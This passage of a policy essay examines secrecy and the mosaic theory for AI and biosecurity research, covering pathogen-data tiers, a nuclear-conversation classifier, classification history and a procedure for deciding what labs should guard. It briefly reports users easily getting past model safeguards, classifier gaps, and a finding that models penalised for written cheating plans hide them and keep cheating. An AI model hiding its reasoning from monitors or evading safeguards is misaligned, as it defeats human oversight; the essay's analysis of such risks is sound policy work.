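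Leaving data out of a model's training is therefore easy to undo while the data remain public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point and quotes Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, as saying that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data are risky. Some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling a narrow set of new data before anyone publishes it. They sort biological data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The lowest level covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. The next three cover, in order, general patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms, viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and how human viruses spread and cause disease. The highest level covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous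 than their natural forms.

Restrictions would tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computing environment, and only checked results would leave it. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England and the United States, though not for training large AI models. Researchers who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take its weights with them.

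The proposal depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' expectation that a model cannot easily work out what a virus does from its genetic sequence alone, which would make the results of laboratory experiments the key piece. The mosaic theory calls this assumption into question. Many sequences are already public, but the experiments are expensive and often have not been done yet. If the assumption holds, withholding a small amount of data could keep a great deal of knowledge from outsiders. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If such models keep improving, the restricted data will add less to what anyone can infer from public data, and they say the framework would then need revision.

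Nobody has settled how wide the controls should be. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks whether covering data linked to human pathogens would be enough or whether the controls must go further. Broad controls could slow the response to an outbreak, a worry that *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises about this proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials recognised the outbreak, but in the weeks before, a scientist trying to identify a new virus might still be waiting for approval.

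Developers can also restrict access to the finished tool. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool. This approach works even when the training data are public, as long as the developer keeps the weights private.

### The nuclear classifier

A government that wants AI companies to block dangerous answers has to tell them what is dangerous, but in the nuclear case that information is itself secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, found a way around this with Anthropic.

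Staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year trying to get nuclear weapons information out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which did not learn the weapons information itself. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as they happen. Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on invented ones, and the NNSA confirmed that the labels were right.

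The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall, so nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which means only about 80 were harmless. With no errors in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent. At that rate, if 10 of every 10,000 real nuclear conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 370 harmless ones.

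The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running. But the company was using it on only part of Claude's traffic, so 94.8 per cent is not the share of all dangerous conversations that it would catch. It also does not cover models that people run on their own computers.

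### Materials, equipment and model behaviour

Control of materials is the main safeguard against nuclear weapons, which is why Phillips, the Princeton student, wanted the government to guard plutonium better. Selden later thought that a terrorist group could make a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Keeping the design secret still makes a weapon harder to build and reduces the number of people who could try, so it is worth doing where it takes little effort.

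Dangerous work in biology does not depend on a scarce material that can be controlled like plutonium. It uses much of the same equipment as ordinary research, and a small sample of a living thing can be grown into a large one. This makes information relatively more important and the remaining physical checks more valuable. Companies that make DNA to order already flag sensitive requests for human review, and operators of automated laboratories could do the same with requests for experiments. Such checks work even if the customer got the idea from a model. Nobody can recall a published paper, but a supplier can tighten its checks after discovering a new danger.

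An AI company can refuse questions, watch for patterns across conversations and ban users, which a journal or a library cannot do. But most participants in Zhang's study got past the safeguards without much difficulty, and open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. Filtering their training data makes open models less dangerous on their own, but giving one a search tool undoes part of the benefit. A developer that relies on filtering therefore also depends on what other people have left on the web.

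The case for withholding information is strongest when a finding is new, expensive to reproduce and hard to infer from public information. The results of an expensive experiment on how a virus could become more dangerous may meet all three conditions. A summary of well-known papers, even on an alarming subject, meets none of them unless it adds an expert's judgment about which papers are right.

Even then, secrecy mostly gives people time to prepare defences. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

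## What it costs to keep too much secret

Secrecy about a dangerous experiment can give others time to prepare, but officials can use similar reasoning to withhold almost anything. Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* describes how far US courts have let them go. In *Halperin v. CIA*, the requesters asked what the CIA had paid in legal fees. The D.C. Circuit saw no apparent way for the figures to endanger national security, but it let the CIA withhold them because, combined with other small leads, they might help someone identify a covert transaction. In 2004 the Seventh Circuit accepted that the CIA could withhold all the information it had gathered from public sources, because whoever sorted it might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch.

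The ruling on legal fees at least rested on an inference that somebody could describe. The argument about public sources requires only the chance that an official might overlook an inference, and that chance exists for every document an agency holds. An official can now add that an AI model might draw the overlooked inference, which is just as hard to rule out.

### Why officials withhold too much

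In 1956 the US defence secretary asked Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, and four retired senior officers to find out why secrets were leaking. Their Committee on Classified Information (1956) concluded that the department leaked too much and also withheld too much. It attributed the withholding partly to superiors, who might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing something sensitive but rarely criticised anyone for protecting too much.

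Suppose an official reviews 1,000 reports and suspects that one of them could help an adversary, but doesn't know which. The official's safest choice is to withhold all 1,000, because releasing them risks a reprimand and nobody gets promoted for releasing the 999 harmless ones. The people who would have used those reports rarely complain, because they don't know what was in them. An engineer might spend six months on a test without ever learning that the government had already run it.

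The mosaic theory holds that harmless documents can together reveal a secret, which gives officials more reason to withhold them. An official accused of releasing too much can normally answer that the document contained nothing sensitive, but under the mosaic theory that answer is no longer a defence.

A mistaken classification is also harder to undo than to make. The committee observed that classifying a document was quick, while declassifying it meant consulting the office that had classified it and notifying everyone who held a copy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, agencies spent only about $44.7 million on declassification in fiscal 2009, out of $8.8 billion on the whole classification system, or roughly $1 in every $200.

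### Seventy years of official criticism

The Coolidge committee was especially doubtful about classifying compilations of unclassified items, which it listed among attempts "to do the impossible". Another example was hiding the appearance of a test aircraft that the manufacturer had to roll out beside a public highway. The committee thought leaking such a compilation probably only saved an enemy some time and effort. It also found that many staff had become casual about handling classified papers because there were so many of them. Quist later warned about the same loss of credibility. But the committee found no case of officials using classification to hide mistakes, so caution was probably a bigger cause of overclassification than dishonesty.

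Forty years later, a commission created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reached similar conclusions. Its 1997 *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. The commission objected that officials deciding whether to classify information considered only the damage disclosure would do, not the cost of protecting the information or the benefit of releasing it. It proposed a law requiring them to consider the public benefit of disclosure. Congress never passed it, and officials still base classification on the damage disclosure would do.

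The Moynihan Commission also explained how one unnecessary decision can affect many documents. According to its *Rethinking Classification*, officials with original authority made only 6 per cent of classification decisions. The other 94 per cent were derivative, meaning that people carried over the classification of an existing document or followed a guide. About three million people could do this, so a needless entry in a guide could spread to thousands of documents without anyone reconsidering it.

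These problems were known before 1997. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, a House subcommittee recommended in 1958 that people who overclassify be disciplined, and a Pentagon commission found in 1985 that classification decisions received little scrutiny. Congress tried again in October 2010 with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which aimed to stop unnecessary classification and help agencies share information with one another, with state and local governments and with companies. It required inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, to check whether their agencies were following classification rules.

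Giving fewer officials original classification authority did not reduce the number of classification decisions. Almost 60,000 officials had that authority in the early 1970s, compared with 1,661 in fiscal 2024. Agencies made an estimated 3.6 million classification decisions in 1995. In fiscal 2016, they made 39,240 original decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one (Price, 2017, in *National Archives*). Part of the increase came from counting e-mails and other electronic records. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2018) cautioned that changes in volume do not show whether the decisions were legitimate.

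The cost of classification is also poorly measured. The National Archives put government spending on it at over $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) estimated that companies spent another $1.49 billion. The government figure is about twice the 2009 total, but the 2009 total left out six intelligence agencies, so the two may not be comparable. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted that the next annual report gave no cost figure.

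ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) explains that agencies' spending data fluctuate too much to support reliable conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether actual spending had changed that much. Even accurate totals would cover only government spending, not losses to everyone else.

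Appeals are better evidence of how often officials classify documents wrongly. Unredacted reported that the interagency panel that hears appeals upheld agencies' classification decisions in full only 7 per cent of the time in fiscal 2018. People tend to appeal when they think a document should be released, so the error rate for all classified documents is probably much lower than this suggests.

The guides that staff follow are another weak point. ISOO examined nine of them in fiscal 2024 and found eight deficient. Some of the faults were formal, such as a missing signature, but three guides gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader.

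The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (May 2026) describes overclassification as a continuing concern. One document the Board wants released is a 7,000-word summary of what presidents' daily intelligence briefings reported about al-Qaeda in the three years before the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission, whose staff compiled the summary, said it should be released, but it was still classified more than two decades later.

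### The 1986 attempt to control databases

The closest precedent for today's worry about AI models comes from the 1980s, when US officials feared that foreign users would assemble secrets from computer databases. In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government computers and telecommunications. The directive was based partly on the mosaic theory and gave the NSA the lead role in setting policy. GAO, Congress's auditor, called it a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985).

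In October 1986 John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, sent cabinet departments, the armed services and the intelligence agencies another directive, the *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. Its definition of "sensitive" extended beyond defence to economic, industrial and even agricultural information whose disclosure could harm the government's interests.

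Two weeks later Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon official, spoke to a convention of database companies. Physics Today (1987) quoted her as saying that the only question was "where will the controls be applied?" Jack Simpson ran Mead Data Central, which operated the legal and news databases LEXIS and NEXIS. He recalled that the companies were all asking how they could deny customers access and police their own systems. They had no good way to do it, because a foreign intelligence service could subscribe through an American company or send someone to a library, where many of the same articles were on the shelves.

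The administration had never announced the policy or invited comment on it. According to Physics Today, it would have extended security procedures to unclassified government databases and to private information held in computers. Scientific societies, library associations, civil liberties groups and database companies all opposed it. In March 1987 Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, withdrew the directive.

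Control of unclassified data was still in dispute. Agres's *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* reported later that year that NSDD-145 remained unrevised and that the NSA was still setting policy. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment questioned whether a defence agency should control matters central to civilian interests. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which transferred authority over standards for unclassified data to a civilian agency, according to The Scientist's *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*.

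Agencies kept inventing their own restrictions, and a decade later the Moynihan Commission found at least 52 markings in use on unclassified information. Some officials admitted to classifying information improperly because they didn't trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. A 2010 order replaced the markings with a single system for controlled unclassified information, but only half of agencies had finished writing their policies for it by the end of fiscal 2024.

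Poindexter's staff were right that a searchable database helps a foreign analyst. But the controls would have inconvenienced every customer to slow a few, who had other ways to get the material. A rule that AI companies must stop their models from combining public technical papers would have the same flaw, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers could ignore it.

### China's limits on foreign readers

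China has gone further than Reagan's officials did. In spring 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut foreign subscribers off from parts of its collection, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, which sells financial and business data, also restricted what some foreign customers could see about Chinese companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had acted partly because American think tanks were using open Chinese sources to study sensitive subjects such as military technology.

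These limits may have protected more than the American plan would have. Foreigners often can't get a Chinese dissertation or company record anywhere else, so blocking access could deny them a key piece of information, whereas many of the articles in an American database were also in print. But analysts keep what they have downloaded, and can ask someone inside China to look up the rest. The limits also affect people with no interest in military secrets. A foreign manufacturer can't easily check who owns a supplier, and Chinese scientists lose readers abroad.

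### High walls around narrow areas

In September 1985, a year after NSDD-145, Reagan signed NSDD-189, which took a very different approach. It says that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. If the research is not classified, the government may not restrict the work or its publication unless a statute allows it.

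The directive followed a 1982 study by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that universities and open scientific publication accounted for very little of it. It recommended leaving nearly all university research open. A few areas might need limited restrictions short of classification, but only if they met four conditions:

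- The technology is developing quickly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military uses, or has both military and civilian uses and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries that protect the information equally well.

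People often summarise this approach as building high walls around narrow areas. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had given similar advice in 1970. It concluded that secrecy is less useful in research than close to design and production, where it protects detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. It thought the government could cut classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent, a figure based on the judgement of experienced scientists rather than a count of documents.

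Some AI research would meet the first three of Corson's conditions, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The fourth is the hardest to meet because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and rivals may find a technique independently within months. The detailed settings for one company's largest training run might pass the test, but a training method that several countries are close to finding would not.

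NSDD-189 can also leave the government with too little choice. In December 2011 an advisory board asked two teams to remove key details from papers on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Officials tried to find a way to share the details only with scientists who needed them, but could not set one up quickly. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published in full. Classification would have kept the details from health researchers in other countries, so officials had no practical option between full publication and near-total secrecy.

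### What AI labs hold back

NSDD-189 restrains only the government. A company can withhold its own research for any reason, and labs have become much more willing to do so. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had added layers of review and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. By late 2026 labs were also withholding research for national security reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their methods for finding flaws in cryptography.

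A six-month embargo is among the milder restrictions. If rivals have a 10 per cent chance each month of rediscovering a technique, there is nearly an even chance that one of them will have found it by the time the paper appears. Publication then gives away much less, and outside researchers get the result six months late instead of never. An embargo with no end date does them far more harm.

Secrecy harms safety research most when a finding about risk also reveals how a lab trains its models. In March 2025 OpenAI published evidence that penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and keep cheating. Every lab that trains reasoning models could use that warning. If OpenAI had kept it secret to protect its training methods, other labs might have made their models harder to monitor without realising it. A lab that withholds such a result keeps any advantage,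 while its rivals and the public suffer most of the harm, so a lab's own interests are a poor guide to how much it should publish.

Secrecy within a lab can do similar damage. Schulhofer argues that compartmentalisation, which divides information so that few people or systems hold all of it, kept some information from decision-makers and contributed to the intelligence failures before September 11. A safety team that doesn't know how its own company trained a model might likewise see strange behaviour but be unable to trace the cause.

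Outside checks are also much less useful if the checker can't publish the evidence. METR, a knowledgeable outsider, saw the evidence behind its redacted assessment of Anthropic, which is better than no check. But everyone else has to trust METR's judgement, and another evaluator can't repeat the analysis or look for mistakes in it.

Scientists build careers on published work, so publication limits make a lab less attractive to some of them. A former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish kills a research career. High pay can make up for this, but scientists who leave for a lab with looser rules take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them. The security clearances that the NSA was considering for cryptography work would further limit who could be hired, since foreign citizens generally can't get them.

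The public has the least information. It learned of the cryptography pause only from unnamed sources, and by October it had not seen the framework for model releases. Secrecy about the rules is harder to justify than secrecy about the methods, because knowing who must hold a clearance or which agency can delay a model would not help anyone break encryption.

Nobody has measured these losses in AI, and some may be small because labs still publish a good deal of safety work and researchers at different companies talk to one another. But the lack of a measurement doesn't justify assuming the losses are zero, as officials have tended to do with classification.

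### When secrecy is too weak

A lab could take all these drawbacks of secrecy seriously and still publish too much. Publishing can't be undone, unlike withholding a paper, and AI developers may soon train models on the text. If a paper would probably save other researchers a few months but has a small chance of helping someone cause mass harm, waiting to publish can be the better choice.

A harmful result is more likely to be published when several groups have it. Suppose ten labs each discover the same result, which none of them should publish, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious group decides for all the others. Labs that could have published safely also bear the burdens of secrecy without being protected by it.

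Failures of secrecy can be as hard to see as the harm it does. The Coolidge committee suspected that the most damaging leaks were those nobody had discovered. Schulhofer points out that no document released after a FOIA lawsuit is known to have damaged national security. This is somewhat reassuring, but judges have ordered releases cautiously, and a foreign analyst who found one of the documents useful would have kept quiet about it.

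The case for waiting also assumes that the holder will eventually reconsider. The US government has a poor record of doing so. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission counted over 1.5 billion pages that were more than 25 years old and still classified.

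## How a lab or agency can decide what to guard

A lab or agency has to decide whether to guard a new result before a paper, talk or product makes it public. The order in which it asks questions matters, because the early ones take little work and can end the inquiry. In *Security Classification of Information*, a manual for government classifiers, Quist (1993) told officials to first define the information precisely and say why it needed protection. They were then to ask whether the government could control it, and whether adversaries already knew it or could readily get it. They were to weigh risks against benefits and decide how long the secrecy should last only after answering those questions.

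In 1993 officials had to judge for themselves what adversaries could readily get. A lab or agency can now test this with an AI model, which brings the procedure to eight steps.

### 1. State the secret in one sentence

The sentence should say what an outsider would know after learning the secret. "Our training work" only names a topic, and nobody can test whether a topic has leaked. "Training on the hardest examples last cuts our computing costs by a quarter" is a claim that an outsider could get right or wrong.

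Labs often describe the secret too broadly. A lab can check for this by asking two people who know the result to each write a sentence describing the secret, without consulting each other. If their sentences differ, the lab hasn't yet decided what it is guarding. Many such sentences also contain two secrets, that something works and how it works, and the lab needs to decide separately whether to guard each. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the existence of the cryptographic flaws they found but withheld their methods for finding them.

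### 2. List the pieces and who controls each

The list should include everything a reader would need to work out the secret, such as papers, settings, measurements and equipment. Each entry should show whether the item is public and whether the holder, a partner under contract or an outsider controls it. A list with nothing from a competitor or a university is almost certainly incomplete, because people tend to list only their own documents.

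For the pieces it controls, the lab should also list every form they take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one training recipe can exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief could copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer to talk. The list should also include former employees, because they may not realise that what they remember is proprietary.

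### 3. Test what a model can infer from the public record

The holder should run the test on a system it controls, using a strong model and a prompt written by someone who doesn't know the secret. The most useful result is an estimate of the resources a rival would need to get from the public record to a confirmed answer. If the model lists 20 candidates, including the right one, the rival has up to 20 experiments to run.

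A model may fail to work out a secret because the secret is safe or because the model is too weak. To tell which, a lab or agency can test it on an old secret of the same kind that became public after the model's training ended, giving it only the material that was public before the secret came out. If the model misses that one too, its failure on the new secret is weak evidence that the new secret is safe. A model that succeeds may have only guessed. To check, a colleague can invent a false secret that sounds equally plausible. If the model proposes the false one as often as the true one, it is probably guessing.

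### 4. Find the key pieces

Next, the lab or agency can remove items one at a time and in groups to see which removals make the model fail. This measures marginal disclosure, and removing groups catches duplicates that single removals miss.

People easily mistake a piece that was hard to get for a key piece. A lab may have spent four months finding the right setting for a new method, but if a rival can find one nearly as good in a week of trials, withholding the setting delays the rival by only a week. To check for this, the lab can give the other pieces to an engineer who has never seen the setting and let the engineer experiment. Tests that involve only reading will not reveal the problem.

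### 5. Estimate the delay and the harm it prevents

Secrecy delays some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for the release of AI models, and the reasoning also applies to research results. Members of each group get an adequate substitute by other means at a rate λ, so the chance that a member has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

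After one year, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would therefore add 39 percentage points to the adversaries' chance of having the capability and 50 points to the defenders', so in this example secrecy holds back the defenders more. But an amateur with no other way to get the capability has a rate near zero, so release would add almost 100 points to their chance. Commey finds that either openness or control can be better, depending on how much harm amateurs could do and how much of the loss would be permanent.

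Giving defenders an early copy can help, but only if they put a defence in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2, and adversaries have Commey's rate of 0.95. A six-month head start then succeeds 52 per cent of the time and a one-year head start 64 per cent. No head start, however long, would succeed more than 68 per cent of the time, because some adversaries will succeed before the defenders are ready.

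Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that controls on dangerous AI capabilities tend to weaken even if nobody changes them. Once a leading lab has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more people find it worth acquiring. Export controls and limits on cloud computing can raise the cost for a while. The time gained should go into building defences and controlling the scarce inputs needed to turn a capability into harm. Sytsma also recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of people to watch rises.

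An estimate of how long secrecy will delay adversaries is suspect if it gives the same delay for all of them, or if nobody can say what defenders will do with the time. A company protecting a commercial lead benefits from the delay itself, but if defenders don't use the time to prepare for a weapon, delaying it only postpones the harm.

### 6. Count the cost

Security spending is the easiest drawback of secrecy to measure, but often not the largest. Quist gave officials six criteria for judging the risks of disclosure and eight for judging its benefits. The benefits include progress in the government's own programme, general scientific progress, public discussion and the credibility of the classification system.

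For AI labs, one of the larger drawbacks of secrecy is that outsiders can't see how the most capable models are being used. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that labs should report specific information about the models they use for their own research, and that they can do so while protecting their security and intellectual property. If that is right, a lab doesn't need to withhold everything about such a model to protect its secrets.

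Guarding a result takes money, but it also deprives people who would have used the result, and an estimate that counts only spending omits that loss. To gauge it, the lab or agency can ask one of those people, such as a safety researcher on another team, what they would do without the result.

### 7. Choose a measure

Publishing is the right choice if a model can already work out the secret easily, or if publication would do little harm. A lab or agency can delay publication if the danger is temporary, such as a software flaw awaiting a repair. It can publish part of a result if it can separate the key piece and withhold it. If staff must keep using the secret, it can compartmentalise it. Government protection makes sense when a leak would harm the whole country and the likely thief is a foreign state, but it usually means accepting government control over the work.

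Partial release can take several forms. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the broad lessons of risk models widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact numbers. For outside reviews of a lab, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options that range from disclosing nothing, to disclosing only that a review took place, to publishing a summary of the scope, findings and limits without the detailed evidence. Evaluators can also say whether the redactions affect their conclusions, so readers know how far to trust the summary.

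A redacted paper may still reveal the missing piece through its references or the gap in its argument. The lab should rerun the model test on the exact version it plans to release.

#### RAND's five security levels

How strictly to compartmentalise depends on the likely thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted a RAND framework designed to protect model weights. Their version matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

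| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, encryption, intrusion detection |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Formal compartments, behavioural monitoring, no personal devices |
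| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, travel limits |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, cleared staff, no remote work, possibly living on site |

How hard an insight is to keep secret depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, what form it takes, and whether outsiders can observe it. Its value to a thief also depends on how well it transfers to other systems and how long it stays useful. The RAND team saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't assume that its most valuable ideas are also the easiest to defend.

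The 44 ways of stealing an insight fall into nine categories, from software exploits and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Thirty-eight come from the framework for weights. The other six matter more for insights, because a few details can be enough to reveal one. They include looking over someone's shoulder, watching or listening from outside the building, and getting an employee to reveal details in a seemingly innocent conversation. AI tools inside a lab are another risk. For example, a coding assistant with access to every team's files could complete an engineer's line of code with a method the engineer has no permission to see.

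The ratings behind the framework come largely from a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended in person and ten remotely. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well defences would work. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They agreed on the first two levels and on the need for compartments, but disagreed about physical security. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Only one participant was listed as a specialist in AI research, so the workshop is better evidence of what attackers can do than of how much the stricter levels would slow research.

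Tighter security could slow research severely. In the report's example, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret recipe depends on the data. With ordinary security, she reads the recipe. At level 2, her manager gets her a summary. At level 3, the summary omits the techniques and reaches her through a monitored channel, and at level 4, two people must also approve it. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her answer arrives on a storage device that two people hand over at a designated place. Levels 4 and 5 may also require government help and years of preparation.

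The framework covers only unauthorised acquisition, so level 5 offers no protection against a rival who works from published papers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection, and they do not estimate the damage from losing each one. A lab therefore needs to complete the first six steps before it can make much use of the framework. If it picks too high a level, staff will probably start swapping details through unofficial channels because the official ones take too long.

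### 8. Set an expiry date and retest

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US official who classifies something must normally specify a "Declassify On" date or event. The date is usually within 10 years and at most 25, and an event must be "reasonably definite and foreseeable". Information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction needs no date. Ten years is far too long for most AI techniques, but the requirement to set an end date is worth copying.

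*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a five-part form for restricting safety research. The form records who could misuse the result and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure applies, and when someone will reconsider the restriction. A missing part is a reason to reject the restriction. A committee that includes an independent reviewer signs the form, and a public log records that the restriction exists. Anyone can contest the restriction, and at least half of the members who hear the challenge must be new to the case.

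Minor training tricks don't warrant a full committee, but the form is short enough to use for each one. The log also needs careful wording, because a rival who sees the category of withheld material can learn where to look.

The lab should retest when a stronger model appears, when a relevant paper comes out, or when someone who knows the secret leaves. Reviews become a formality when people copy the old reasons into each renewal without a new test. A commercial restriction should lapse unless somebody signs a new justification. A hazardous result shouldn't become public through neglect, so on the expiry date a reviewer who had no part in the original decision should decide whether to keep it secret.

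### A training method and a virus

Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary. All the figures are assumptions.

Suppose an AI lab finds that combining five published techniques in a certain order, with an unpublished schedule, cuts the computing needed for training by a third. The lab also has a draft paper on a related subject. It gives a model only the public record and asks 100 times for ten suggestions. The right combination appears in 40 of the 100 lists. When the model also has the draft, the combination appears in 46, a difference that could easily be chance. A rival could test ten suggestions and then run 20 more trials to tune the schedule, which at $30,000 a trial would cost $900,000. Because a rival could find the schedule this way, it is not a key piece, even though it is unpublished.

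A government laboratory has tested 400 published genetic changes to a virus and found the one that lets the virus escape the current vaccine. The model includes that change among its ten suggestions in 3 of 100 attempts, about as often as random guessing would. Testing each change costs $40,000 and needs a specialised laboratory. Repeating the whole search would cost $16 million, which a state could afford but a small group probably couldn't. The identity of the change is a key piece that only the laboratory has.

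Suppose the training method has a 20 per cent chance each month of losing its value because a rival finds it or something better replaces it, while the virus result has a 1 per cent monthly chance of being found by someone else. Suppose also that theft adds 5 percentage points to each monthly risk under ordinary security, and that moving to RAND's level 3 would cost $3 million and cut that addition to 1 point. If these chances stay constant, the average life of a secret in months is 1 divided by its total monthly chance of loss.

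| | Training method | Virus result |
|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds from the public record | 40 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Cost of finding the answer by experiment | $900,000 | up to $16 million |
| Average life, ordinary security | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| Average life, level 3 | 4.8 months | 50 months |

The same security measure keeps the AI lab's training method secret for about 19 more days and the government laboratory's secret safe for almost three more years. Even perfect protection against theft would keep the training method secret for only five months on average, because most of the danger comes from people who can learn it without stealing it. If a month of exclusive use is worth $2 million to the lab, the extra 19 days are worth about $1.3 million, less than half of what the measure costs. The lab also keeps its savings on computing even if rivals learn the method.

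The lab should publish the related paper now, share the schedule only with staff who need it, and stop guarding the secret after six months. By then the method will have only a 19 per cent chance of still being both exclusive and useful, so publishing it will reveal little of value.

The government laboratory should guard its result, but it has to tell at least one manufacturer so that the vaccine can be updated. Suppose the update takes 12 months and each firm told adds 0.5 percentage points to the monthly risk of a leak. With one firm informed, the secret has a 45 per cent chance of lasting the year under ordinary security and a 74 per cent chance at level 3. With four firms, the chance at level 3 falls to 62 per cent, so the laboratory should start with one firm unless telling more would speed up the update.

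If an early leak carried a 1 in 500 chance of an attack costing $50 billion, its expected cost would be $100 million. Raising the chance that the secret lasts the year by 29 percentage points would then be worth about $29 million, nearly ten times the cost of the extra security. An official with the proper authority could classify only the identity of the change, without claiming that 400 published changes form a secret compilation. The restriction should end once the new vaccine is in use.

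A stronger model could change the second answer. If a retest in six months finds the right change among the ten suggestions in 60 of 100 attempts, someone who follows those suggestions would need to spend only $400,000. More locks would then not help much, and the laboratory should spend its money on finishing the vaccine sooner.

### What to borrow from classification by compilation

Like the government, a lab can identify the connection that a compilation adds, assume the reader is an expert, and guard the key piece. A lab worried about a survey of published techniques, for example, should ask what connection the survey reveals that the separate papers don't.

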